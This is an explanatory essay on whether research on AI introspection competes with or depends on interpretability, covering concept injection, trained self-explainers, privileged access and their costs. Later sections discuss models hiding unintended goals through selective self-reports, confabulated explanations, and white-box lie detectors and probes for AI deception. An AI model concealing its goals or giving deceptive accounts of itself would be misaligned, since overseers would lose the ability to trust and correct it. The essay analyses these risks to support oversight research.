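# Does research on AI introspection replace interpretability research or depend on it?

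## Introspection research, interpretability research and what it means for them to compete

Large language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a model's training text and training procedure, but they do not write down what it learns, and nobody can read the finished model the way a programmer reads code. Two lines of research try to make models easier to understand. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes, change some of them and observe the effects. Introspection researchers ask the model about itself and test whether its answers are true.

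Concern about safety motivates much of the funding for both kinds of research. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says one purpose of its interpretability work is to detect when a model's stated reasoning differs from what the model is doing. If a model could describe its own workings accurately, asking it would take far less work than examining its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that anyone can ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat window, with no special tools. But the answer may be false, and the obvious way to check is to examine the model's internals. The survey treats introspective methods as one of six branches of interpretability and leaves the division of resources among the branches as an open problem.

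### Activations, concept vectors and steering

A language model produces text by arithmetic. It cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model adds something to these lists, so a list is a running total of what the layers have computed. These numbers are the model's activations, and they differ with every prompt. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, stay the same across prompts. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

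A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found the direction for "text in capitals" by subtraction. As Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes it, one records the activations h on a prompt written in capitals, records them again on a control prompt, and takes the difference:

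v = h(prompt with the concept) − h(control prompt)

The result, v, is a concept vector. Other researchers average over many prompts of each kind. Ideally, the subtraction removes everything except the concept, but Lindsey warns that a vector may have meanings for the model besides the one the researcher intended.

A concept vector can serve for reading or for writing. To read, researchers multiply v and h entry by entry and add up the products (the dot product, v·h); a large total means that the concept is strongly present. To write, they add the vector to the activations while the model runs:

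h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. This is called steering, and it works partly because the layers also pass information to each other by adding to the running total. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes a demonstration from the year before in which a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model talk about the bridge constantly. In concept injection, researchers steer a model by adding a vector and ask whether it notices anything unusual. In Lindsey's tests, the best models answered correctly some of the time.

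Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Developers continue training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and each example adjusts the weights to make the desired answer more likely. The effect of fine-tuning stays in the model, whereas steering stops when the researcher stops adding the vector.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

A self-report is anything a model says about itself, accurate or not. Training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can fluently describe its internal states whatever they are. A confabulation is a plausible description that does not depend on the state it supposedly describes.

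Lindsey sets four conditions for genuine introspection. First, the model's report about itself must be accurate. Second, the report must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but the description is ungrounded if the model merely picked up the phrase in training. Third, the internal state must influence the report through the activations and not through the model's earlier output, because any reader of the transcript could also infer tampering from the model's odd replies. Fourth, the model must register the state internally before putting it into words. If someone steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that has become the likeliest next word, without having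 recognised anything. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

For questions about funding, introspection can be defined as accurate self-report that depends on the model's own internal state and not only on what an outsider could infer. The requirement that it go beyond what an outsider could infer is called privileged access, and *Introspective Interpretability* (Belinda Li, 2026) makes it testable. A model has privileged access to itself if it explains itself better than a second model does, given the same training and computing resources and the same view of the first model's inputs and outputs. This matters to funders because if an outside model did equally well, there would be no particular reason to pay for introspection.

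Researchers define introspection differently. Lindsey would reserve the term for reports about present internal states, and uses "self-modelling" for a model's predictions of how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt. Li's definition covers both, provided that the self-description causally tracks the behaviour or mechanism.

### Three kinds of introspection research

Introspection researchers do three rather different jobs, and each has its own relation to interpretability.

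Some studies measure self-report in existing models by asking a model about itself and scoring its answers. Scoring is hard because it requires ground truth, an independently known fact to compare the report with. Without it, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, a true report scores the same as one that merely sounds true, and a model that always claims to notice something does as well as one that really does. To create ground truth, the experimenters in that paper run a model on an ordinary benchmark question, alter one piece of its internal computation and ask it what changed. They also show a copy of the model only the visible output. A report must beat the copy's score to carry more information than an outside reader could infer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same doubt about earlier tests and re-examines whether their results support the claim that models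 introspect.

Other researchers train a model to report on itself by fine-tuning it on questions about its internals, paired with the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got those answers from interpretability tools. For one type of question they used activation patching, in which they ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded how the output changed. They then trained a model to state the outcome without anyone performing the swap.

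Training alters the model that is supposed to describe itself, so the right answers can go out of date, and Li lists the cost of regenerating them among the open problems. Li and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original model unchanged and training a separate explainer. The explainer could be a copy of the original, but it was then explaining the original rather than itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure called causal bypass, in which the model bases its report on a signal that happens to accompany the state in question rather than on the state itself. The paper's remedy is to train on examples in which researchers have changed the state directly, so that the signal no longer reliably accompanies it.

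The remaining task is to find the internal components that produce a self-report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compare the components that drive a model's decision with those that drive its report on the decision, and propose the degree of overlap as a sign of faithful reporting. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looks for the components that control whether a model reports a change to its activations and which position in the text it names. By ordinary standards, this is interpretability research on self-report. A grant for it would fund both fields, which makes it awkward to describe them as competing for the same money.

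### Three depths of interpretability

The shallowest kind of interpretability reads one known direction. Researchers choose a concept, gather activations from texts that do and do not involve it, and find the direction that separates the two groups, either by subtraction or by training a small classifier called a linear probe. Checking a new text then takes one dot product. However, the method can detect only concepts that researchers thought to look for. Barez and colleagues add that a probe shows which information the activations contain, but showing that the model uses it requires changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the output changes.

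To find concepts that nobody named in advance, researchers have to break the activations down into parts. Going through the list number by number does not work well, because a single number usually takes part in several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and therefore has to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a dictionary D of directions, far more of them than there are dimensions, and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few:

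h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers typically show a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and have it write a label.

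The autoencoders that Li and colleagues used split each layer of an eight-billion-parameter model into about 131,000 features, 32 times the layer's number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues describe some features that duplicate one another and some that fail to reappear when training starts from a different random seed, so the features are not a fixed inventory of what is in the model.

Features describe what a model represents at some point in its computation, and circuits describe how it gets from there to an answer. A circuit is the part of the model's computational network that produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts to see whether the behaviour disappears, and by keeping only those parts to see whether it survives. These tests give the strongest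 evidence and take the most work. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain the choice of a single token, and a behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

Their survey compares the branches, rating the attempt at a complete mechanistic account low on scalability and high on robustness to deception, and introspective methods the reverse. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show why anyone would want to replace one approach with the other, and why doing so looks risky.

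### Rivals, partners or both

Two lines of research are substitutes if spending on one lowers the value of the next dollar spent on the other, and complements if it raises that value. A household that buys a car gets less out of the next dollar it spends on bus tickets, which are a substitute for the car, and more out of the next dollar it spends on petrol, which is a complement. Let V(s, m) be the value of what a funder learns from spending s on introspection research and m on interpretability. The two are complements where ∂²V/∂s∂m is positive and substitutes where it is negative. Because the definition concerns only the next dollar, both can be worth funding even if they are substitutes, just as a household with a car may still use the bus when the car is being repaired.

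Economists have applied the same idea to information. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) call two signals complements if each becomes more valuable once the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. They require this to hold in every decision problem. A funder can use a less demanding standard and consider only the few decisions the research should inform, such as whether a model is safe to release. The answer may differ from one decision to the next.

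Whether introspection research replaces interpretability research and whether it depends on it are separate questions. The first is about whether the two can answer the same questions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hint in the prompt swayed a model's answer. The auditor can ask the model, or can run experiments on its inputs and activations. If asking were reliable, more spending on the experiments would add little, and the two would be rivals for this purpose.

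The other question is how far the two lines of research are partners, with one supplying something the other needs. Interpretability supplies the concept vectors that researchers inject into models and then ask them about, and it supplied the correct answers that Li and colleagues used to train their models. In the other direction, Barez and colleagues recommend self-reports as a source of hypotheses and as a quick way to choose which components to examine closely, which would let researchers get more from each hour with the expensive tools.

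Introspection research can both depend on interpretability research and replace some of it. In the work of Li and colleagues, interpretability tools first write descriptions of some features, and the model under training learns from them. Training cannot start without those descriptions, so at this stage the tools complement introspection. If the trained model can then describe features it has never seen, the tools no longer have to describe those, and further spending on running them looks more like a substitute for introspection. The balance also shifts with the depth of explanation. A reliable self-report about a single concept competes directly with a probe for that concept, but even Li, who is optimistic about self-report, thinks it unlikely that introspection will ever yield a complete account of a model's mechanisms. So a funder has to ask which effect is larger for the kind of work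 under consideration and at the present level of spending.

Researchers lean towards three views of the matter:

- Models trained to describe themselves can take over much of what external interpretability tools now do, with the tools kept on mainly to supply training answers and to grade the results.

- A self-report is worth something as evidence only where interpretability can check it, so that progress in introspection makes interpretability more necessary.

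- The two fields are merging, because researchers now train language models, often copies of the model under study, to put activations directly into plain words.

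## The case that self-report can replace much interpretability work

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of this view, along with a small experiment, in *Looking Inward*. They suggested that researchers might skip much of the slow work of analysing a model's internals and instead ask the model about its beliefs and goals. They reasoned that a model probably contains most of the machinery for decoding its internal states because it already uses them to produce complicated behaviour, whereas a human or a second model would have to learn the decoding from scratch. They hoped that training models on questions with checkable answers would also teach them to answer questions that nobody can check, such as whether training has left a model with goals its developers never intended.

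Binder and colleagues tested a much simpler skill. They gave a model a prompt, for example the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the text it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions of this kind from six datasets and tested them on six others. The questions covered the same properties in training and testing, such as whether a number would be odd or even.

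Training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to predict its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. That gain alone is weak evidence of introspection, because any model could learn something about GPT-4o's habits from 30,000 examples of its behaviour. So the researchers trained a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on the same examples, and it predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. They also ran the test in the other direction. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, although more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another company's model, without any new questions about itself. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour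 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage did not hold on every task. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o predicted whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer about as well as Llama did (76.5% accuracy against 74.5%). Binder and colleagues suspect that models succeed by self-simulation, working out internally what they would write and then reading off the property in question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that this would count as privileged access but adds that the model need only produce an ordinary answer internally and extract a detail from it, without representing its own processing.

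If models predict their own behavior by simulating themselves, the method works only for answers short enough to simulate internally, and anyone can get those answers by running the prompt. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use for this reason. Their result is best read as evidence that models can hold information about themselves that another model trained to predict them lacks. Li examined whether this method can provide useful information.

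### Li's argument

Li argues that ChatGPT's main technologies had existed for years and that the public adopted it because of the chat window. Interpretability tools have become more precise, but they work on models much smaller than those in production, they answer a limited set of questions, and ordinary users cannot operate them. She proposes that people learn about a model's internals by asking the model.

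She calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its mechanisms or behaviour. Her running example is a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. Self-consistency means that if a user's suggestion swayed the diagnosis, the model says so when asked. Causality means that changing either the model's reports or its behaviour should change the other. If developers train the model to defer less to users, its reports should change to match, and if they train it only to state that it ignores users' suggestions, those suggestions should influence its diagnoses less. Privileged access means that the model can explain itself better than an outsider with the same resources could.

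The argument for funding research that trains models to produce explanations starts from a trade-off between scalability and faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model really did. Reverse-engineering a model gives faithful explanations but takes painstaking work on each behaviour. Having AI agents do this work helps less than one might expect, because the tools themselves are slow. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before answering takes almost no work, but nothing guarantees that the reasoning reflects the computation. A model trained to produce explanations is a compromise between these two methods. Its explanations are less faithful than those from reverse-engineering, but it produces them in seconds.

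Such an explainer can be separate from the model, with a different architecture and training, or it can be the model itself. Li counts a model as introspective only if it explains itself better than outside explainers at the same scale, so an introspective model is the better explainer by definition. She acknowledges this circularity and writes that the open question is whether models have privileged access on the explanation tasks people care about. She expects that they do.

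She claims several gains for self-explanation, and the support for them is uneven:

- **Efficiency.** A model has all of its own computation to draw on, and an outside explainer has only what someone passes to it, often just a set of activations. The outsider must also learn to translate another model's internal code. Li can point to experiments here.

- **Generality.** Language models trained on many tasks can combine what they have learned. Li expects a model that can reason and also describe itself to handle kinds of question on which nobody trained it. When she wrote, this was a forecast.

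- **Accessibility.** Users could get answers at whatever level suits them, from individual neurons to a plain summary. Li worries that a separate tool might contradict the chatbot and undermine trust in it. An auditor might want to see exactly that contradiction.

- **Control.** A user could tell the diagnostic model to stop taking the patient's gender into account, and the model would change its procedure. Li grants that a prompt can already attempt this and argues that training explanations and behaviour to agree would make it more reliable. She also expects such training to push models towards mechanisms that are easy to describe. She cites no experiment for either claim.

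### Training a model to report what the tools find

The experiments behind the efficiency claim come from Li and colleagues, who trained a separate explainer for each of three kinds of question.

In the feature task, the explainer receives a direction from inside the target model (the model under study) as though it were a word in the prompt, and describes the kind of text that activates it. For example, it should describe a direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" as something like "city names". In the activation-patching task, the explainer predicts whether swapping in activations from another prompt would change the target's answer, and to what. In the hint task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts whether the answer would change without that line.

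The key comparison is between an explainer that starts as a copy of the target and one that starts as a different model, with both given the same training. In the table, the feature scores are an AI judge's ratings of the descriptions, from 0 to 100. The other scores are the percentage of answers that correctly said both whether the output changed and what it became.

| Task and target model | Copy of the target | Different model | Untrained copy |
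|---|---|---|---|
| Features, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) | 40.1 |
| Patching, Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.0 |
| Patching, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3 8B) | 3.2 |
| Hints, Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.9 |
| Hints, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3 8B) | 8.1 |

The copy does better in every comparison, and training matters more than any other factor. Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about two thirds of the test cases. Without special training, a model's answers about itself are therefore a poor substitute for even the simplest experiment.

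The patching results call for some caution. When Li and colleagues gave the Qwen explainer only the text and the position of the swap, without the swapped-in activation, it scored 59.9, compared with 64.0 with the activation. Most of its performance must come from learned patterns in how Qwen responds to such prompts, and little from the activation itself.

For a funder, the more striking results concern the amount of training data. Li and colleagues retrained the feature explainers on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total. On the judge's ratings, the Llama copy kept 71% of its full-data score, while the Qwen explainer kept 35% of its own, lower score. A third method, which finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description, kept 55%. On three other measures, the copy kept between 80% and 89% of its full performance, and Qwen kept between 24% and 66%. The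 copy's small-data rating was about 54 points, close to the 58.5 that the look-up method achieved with all the data. This is the basis for the claim that self-explanation needs about a hundred times less data than looking up neighbours, although the copy trained on 0.8% of the features still fell short of its own full-data score.

### Where the answers come from

Interpretability tools supplied the training answers for two of the three tasks. For the feature task, other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on Llama, and the descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. For the patching task, Li and colleagues ran the swaps.

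The explainer's training data also included the tools' errors. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score and found the explainer clearly at fault in only 27% of cases. In 43.5%, the original label was vague or wrong. In one of these cases, the library described a feature as representing technical and computational terms, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", as the explainer had said.

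The trained explainer can also describe features slightly better than the library labels it learned from. To test a description without relying on those labels, the researchers gave it to another model, which predicted where in a text the feature would be active, and they compared the predictions with the real activations. The explainer's descriptions scored 45.1 and the library's labels scored 43.3. But the replacement view still depends on interpretability tools for both training and testing, since the explainer learned from the library's labels and only a comparison with real activations could show that it had improved on them.

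The hint task works differently. To learn whether a hint mattered, one deletes it and runs the model again, without looking at any activations. Self-explanation of this kind can therefore grow without white-box interpretability. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, removed one of the obstacles that Li had listed, the need to produce new answers whenever training changes the model. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answers would change without some part of the prompt, using answers taken from the model before training. At the same time they added a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour:

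loss = (error on the explanations) + λ × (drift from the original behaviour)

The model's behaviour still drifted a little. Its explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour on all three tasks (deference to hints, flattering moral judgements and refusals of requests), even though all its training answers described the original behaviour. The effect appeared even with a small penalty (λ of about 0.005) but disappeared with no penalty. If this holds for larger models, developers could generate one set of training answers and keep using it, which would make self-explanation much easier to maintain.

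The evidence for Li's claim of generality is weaker. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that trained explainers generalize to new cases within the setting they were trained in, but have not generalized across different kinds of task. No experiment described so far shows that learning to describe features helps a model predict the outcome of a patching experiment. For now, each new type of question about internals seems to need its own training answers from interpretability tools.

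Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, offer the best evidence of wider transfer. In their system, an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users, guesses at the cause and tests the guess by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models improved on prompts from a source not used in training and on the standard hint test. Training them to explain the cause in their own words gave mixed results. This ability would be the most useful, because an explanation might identify a cause that nobody had thought of.

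### Whether asking is cheaper

The replacement view assumes that a self-report costs less than the work it replaces. A rough calculation shows when this is true. Suppose an interpretability tool answers one question at cost c and a trained model answers it at cost q. Training takes n answers from the tool plus a fixed expense F. If the two kinds of answer are equally good, training pays for itself once the number of questions N satisfies

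N > (F + nc) / (c − q)

Self-explanation is well suited to describing features. Llama's autoencoders contain roughly four million features across 31 layers, and the small-data explainer learned from about 32,000 of them. Asking a trained explainer takes much less computation per feature than the usual labelling procedure, and millions of features could need labels. Self-explanation could therefore take over most of the labelling for users who accept somewhat worse labels.

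In the hint task, by contrast, deleting the hint and rerunning the model takes about as much compute as asking it, so c − q is close to zero and training may never save compute overall. The experiment is also right by construction, whereas the trained Qwen was right 83.4% of the time.

A defender of self-report would reply that deleting the hint works only for someone who already suspects it. Finding the hint is the hard part, and a model's self-report might identify it. But Karvonen and colleagues report that one of their investigations, which starts from an unexplained behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, costs one to two dollars in Claude Opus fees, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator model. For questions about which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, this is a cheap and fairly reliable alternative to self-report that uses neither introspection nor interpretability.

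In one test, interpretability tools also did no better than the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, and asked it to predict the effects of prompt edits. None of the tools improved its predictions. So for this kind of question, the tools offered little for self-report to replace. But the researchers barred methods that change activations, and in other work the same kinds of tools had helped auditors find implanted behaviours.

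Asking a model about itself saves the most money on questions about its internals, but the answers used to train it on them have to come from interpretability tools. On questions about prompts, experiments that don't look inside the model can supply the training answers cheaply, but they can also answer the questions directly.

### Self-knowledge or family resemblance

A different challenge concerns the claim that a model can report on itself better than an outsider can. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same compute or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. The paper compares a weaker standard to showing a patient a thermometer. A patient who reads it and correctly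 announces a fever has reported an internal state, but anyone else in the room could have done the same. Lindsey, whose own experiments are among the most cited evidence that models can introspect, finds this definition more compelling than the looser one it was written to replace.

Their experiment concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and no better than chance in either case. Temperature is a hard case for introspection, though, because it acts on the final probabilities, after the network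 has finished computing, so the network can detect it only through the words already written.

The argument about similarity comes from a separate paper. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself well merely because nothing resembles it more closely than itself. They compared two measures of what a model prefers. For a pair of sentences, the direct measure is the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

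Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure, Meta, is how strongly the model favours sentence 1 when asked which sentence is better English. If model A introspects, its Meta scores should correlate more strongly with its own Direct scores than with any model B's, even if B is nearly identical to A. The test covered 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. More similar models predicted one another better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. None of the correlations exceeded 0.25.

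Song and colleagues suggest that the gap Binder found may also reflect similarity, since Llama and GPT-4o differ in far more than their access to Llama's internals. However, Song's models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did badly before training, so Song's null result does not show what training can achieve.

Li and colleagues' results fit the similarity explanation better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when explaining itself, but its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 in explaining it, and its chat-trained version scored 77.1, differences that are within the noise. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to align its activations with the target's. With Gemma 2 9B as the target, its chat-trained version scored 57.1 and the target itself only 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the similarity of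 activations predicts how well a model will explain the target. They still describe the pattern as privileged access, but the model shares that access with its close relatives.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour, and whether an explanation from another model that gave the same answer helps as much. The model's own explanations were more useful in every model family. But the other explainers always came from a different family, so the advantage could come from self-knowledge or from the explainer's similarity to the model being explained.

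Guo and colleagues provide the strongest reply. Their trained model was nearly identical to its starting point, but where the two models disagreed, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour in 79% of cases on the hint task, 82% on the moral judgements and 63% on the refusals. Patching activations also changed the behaviour and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation reuses part of the computation that produces the behaviour, which resemblance alone would not predict. The patching evidence covers only the hint task, and the main experiments used a single eight-billion-parameter model.

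Barez and colleagues judge that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and it matters for the argument that self-report saves work. If a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from the similarity between explainer and target, a self-report takes no less work than a report by any sufficiently similar model. A sibling model, or a copy trained as an explainer, would still take less work than running the tools on every feature. A funder persuaded by Song and colleagues would then pay for trained explainers and not care whether the model describes itself. Developers can always train a copy of their own model, but an outside auditor without access to the weights cannot, and so has more reason to care whether the deployed model can report on itself.

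### How much Li would replace

Li expects mechanism-level tools to keep supplying training answers and checking the results, and she does not claim that introspection should completely replace the other branches of interpretability. The three-task paper's impact statement goes further. In it, Li and colleagues say they expect self-reports will always be a complement to methods that examine internals or run experiments, and that users must check the reports against those more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

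## The case that self-report needs interpretability to check it

On a stricter view than Li and colleagues take, a report that nobody can verify is weak evidence regardless of the stakes, and only interpretability can verify reports about a model's internals. On this view, progress in introspection would make interpretability more valuable.

### Why an unchecked report is weak evidence

Lindsey starts from the premise that conversation alone cannot separate introspection from confabulation, since both can produce the same sentence. Models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have, and they can misdescribe how they do arithmetic. If a model says it added two numbers by carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, that explanation sounds right even if the model computed the sum another way. Follow-up questions don't solve this, because the model could confabulate those answers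 too.

Checking a model's self-report requires ground truth. Sometimes this is easy to get, as when an auditor deletes a hint from the prompt and reruns the model to see whether its answer changes. But reruns can't show which concept a model is representing as it reads a sentence, or which steps it used to compute a sum, because many different computations could give the same output. That ground truth has to come from the activations. Researchers can sometimes avoid reading activations by training a habit into a model and checking whether it reports the habit, but then they know the ground truth only for the model they altered.

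Even with access to the activations, researchers can often confirm only part of a report. When Lindsey injected the concept vector for text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injected thought, linked it to loudness or shouting, and called it "overly intense". Lindsey could confirm the detection and the topic because he had injected the concept, but he could not check the intensity, which he suspects the prompt suggested. In another test, described by Anthropic, researchers wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply and injected the matching concept into its earlier activations. The model then accepted the word as intentional and said it had been thinking of a short story.

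Training makes the problem worse. Pretraining teaches a model how people describe their own thoughts, and later training pushes it towards answers that people rate highly. Both stages reward a plausible account of the model's internals without directly rewarding an accurate one. A model could therefore seem to get better at describing itself without becoming more accurate.

Training on verified answers fixes this only for the kinds of questions whose answers can be checked. Binder and colleagues hoped that the skill would carry over to other questions, but if nobody can check those answers, nobody can tell whether the model's reports are accurate or only sound accurate.

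A small calculation shows how little a denial can be worth. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal (call this H) and asks the model, which says no. The auditor should then update as follows:

odds of H after the denial = prior odds of H × P(denial | H) / P(denial | not H)

In an invented example, models without a hidden goal deny having one 99% of the time, and models with one deny it 95% of the time. A denial would then lower the probability that a model has a hidden goal only from 10% to 9.6%. Training a model to come across as a harmless assistant brings the two denial rates closer together, which makes a denial even weaker evidence.

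A reader of Neel Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that asking a model about its hidden goals looks powerful in published experiments because the researchers had not trained their test models hard to say reassuring things. Companies put far more care into a chatbot's persona, so in real products the model's activations may be more faithful than its words. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies interpretability, agreed in principle.

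Lindsey argues that a model that introspects well might better recognise when its objectives differ from those its developers intended, and might learn to hide the difference by reporting selectively or disguising its internal states. He presents this as a risk to watch for in later models, since the abilities he measured were unreliable. Anthropic describes a more innocent failure, in which the model does not notice some of its internal processes, much as people do not notice their subconscious ones, so its report is sincere but wrong. An auditor who has only the model's text cannot reliably tell whether the model is hiding a goal, has one it has not noticed, or has none.

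### The forecast of lie detectors

Lindsey expects that if models come to know themselves well enough to mislead people, the most important role of interpretability may shift from dissecting mechanisms to building "lie detectors" that validate what models say about those mechanisms. Researchers now dissect a model because it cannot tell them how it works. If it could, they would need to know whether to believe it.

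*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines a lie detection method as one that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie for the model in question. The model matters because the same false sentence can be a lie from a model that has the correct information and an honest mistake from one that doesn't. For this reason, FAR.AI favours white-box detectors, which can use information that a model has but does not state. A black-box monitor has to catch the lie without seeing inside the model, so it has to become more capable as the models do.

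However, a lie detector in this sense tests only sincerity, by comparing the model's statements with what it represents as true. A model that sincerely misdescribes its own arithmetic would pass. Catching that error requires comparing the description with the computation itself, which is the dissection that Lindsey expects to matter less. The forecast therefore works best for questions whose answers the model represents but might hide, such as what its goals are. Dissection is still necessary for questions about mechanisms that the model may not represent.

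The forecast also implies both replacement and dependence, because self-report would take over some of the work of dissecting models and create demand for detectors. A funder who believed the forecast would move money within interpretability and would not necessarily reduce the total.

### What interpretability can do for self-report

Researchers can use interpretability to produce the answers used to train a model to describe itself, to score the model's reports in tests, or to catch false reports when someone is relying on them. These uses require different depths of understanding, and researchers have made much more progress on some than on others.

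Researchers can produce training answers without tracing a full circuit. Feature descriptions and activation patching were enough for Li and colleagues, and their explainer slightly outperformed its own training labels, so the labels can contain some errors. Random errors tend to average out in training, but the model will learn systematic ones. The same tool should not both supply the training answers and grade the results. If a model learned its answers from one sparse autoencoder, its agreement with that autoencoder shows mainly that it learned them. Lindsey did not train models to introspect but proposes it as future work, and suggests that a small amount of training might remove differences between models that come from post-training rather than introspective ability. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his exercises, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals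 did better.

Of the ways to check self-reports, scoring them in tests can require the least understanding of the model. In concept injection, the researcher knows the right answer because they chose the concept, and doesn't need to know how the model processes it. Several groups have run tests of this kind, but the tests can only score reports on states that someone knows how to create, and Lindsey's mostly used single concepts. He asks whether the method could extend to propositions, preferences and behavioral tendencies. An auditor would mostly want to ask about these, for example whether the model intends to mislead the user. Models also never encounter injected concepts in training, so a good score may not carry over to states that arise naturally.

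Catching false reports in deployment is harder because researchers did not create the state being reported, so they don't know the correct answer in advance. A linear probe could in principle catch them, and it takes little enough compute to run on every reply. The probe would need a direction that means roughly "this statement is false and the model represents it as false", and that meaning would have to hold across topics and in future models. When the report is about how the model produced an answer, a probe is not enough. Checking it requires a circuit for that particular answer, which researchers can rarely produce for a long reply.

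This job is only partly done. FAR.AI's article, which calls for more research funding in this area, reports early signs that its white-box methods hold up under adversarial pressure. Another reader of Nanda's essay pointed to a strategic deception detector from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that used linear probes and was, by the reader's account, 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data from new generations of models, but thought it might be possible on a well-studied model in a domain with reasonable ground truth.

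Such accuracy figures are also hard to establish reliably. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as honest or deceptive, which researchers lack. To label a false answer as a lie, researchers must know that the model had the right answer and set out to mislead, rather than being mistaken or playing a part that the prompt suggested. Drawing on conceptual arguments, earlier experiments and new case studies, they judge that the proposed workarounds are valuable but appear insufficient alone.

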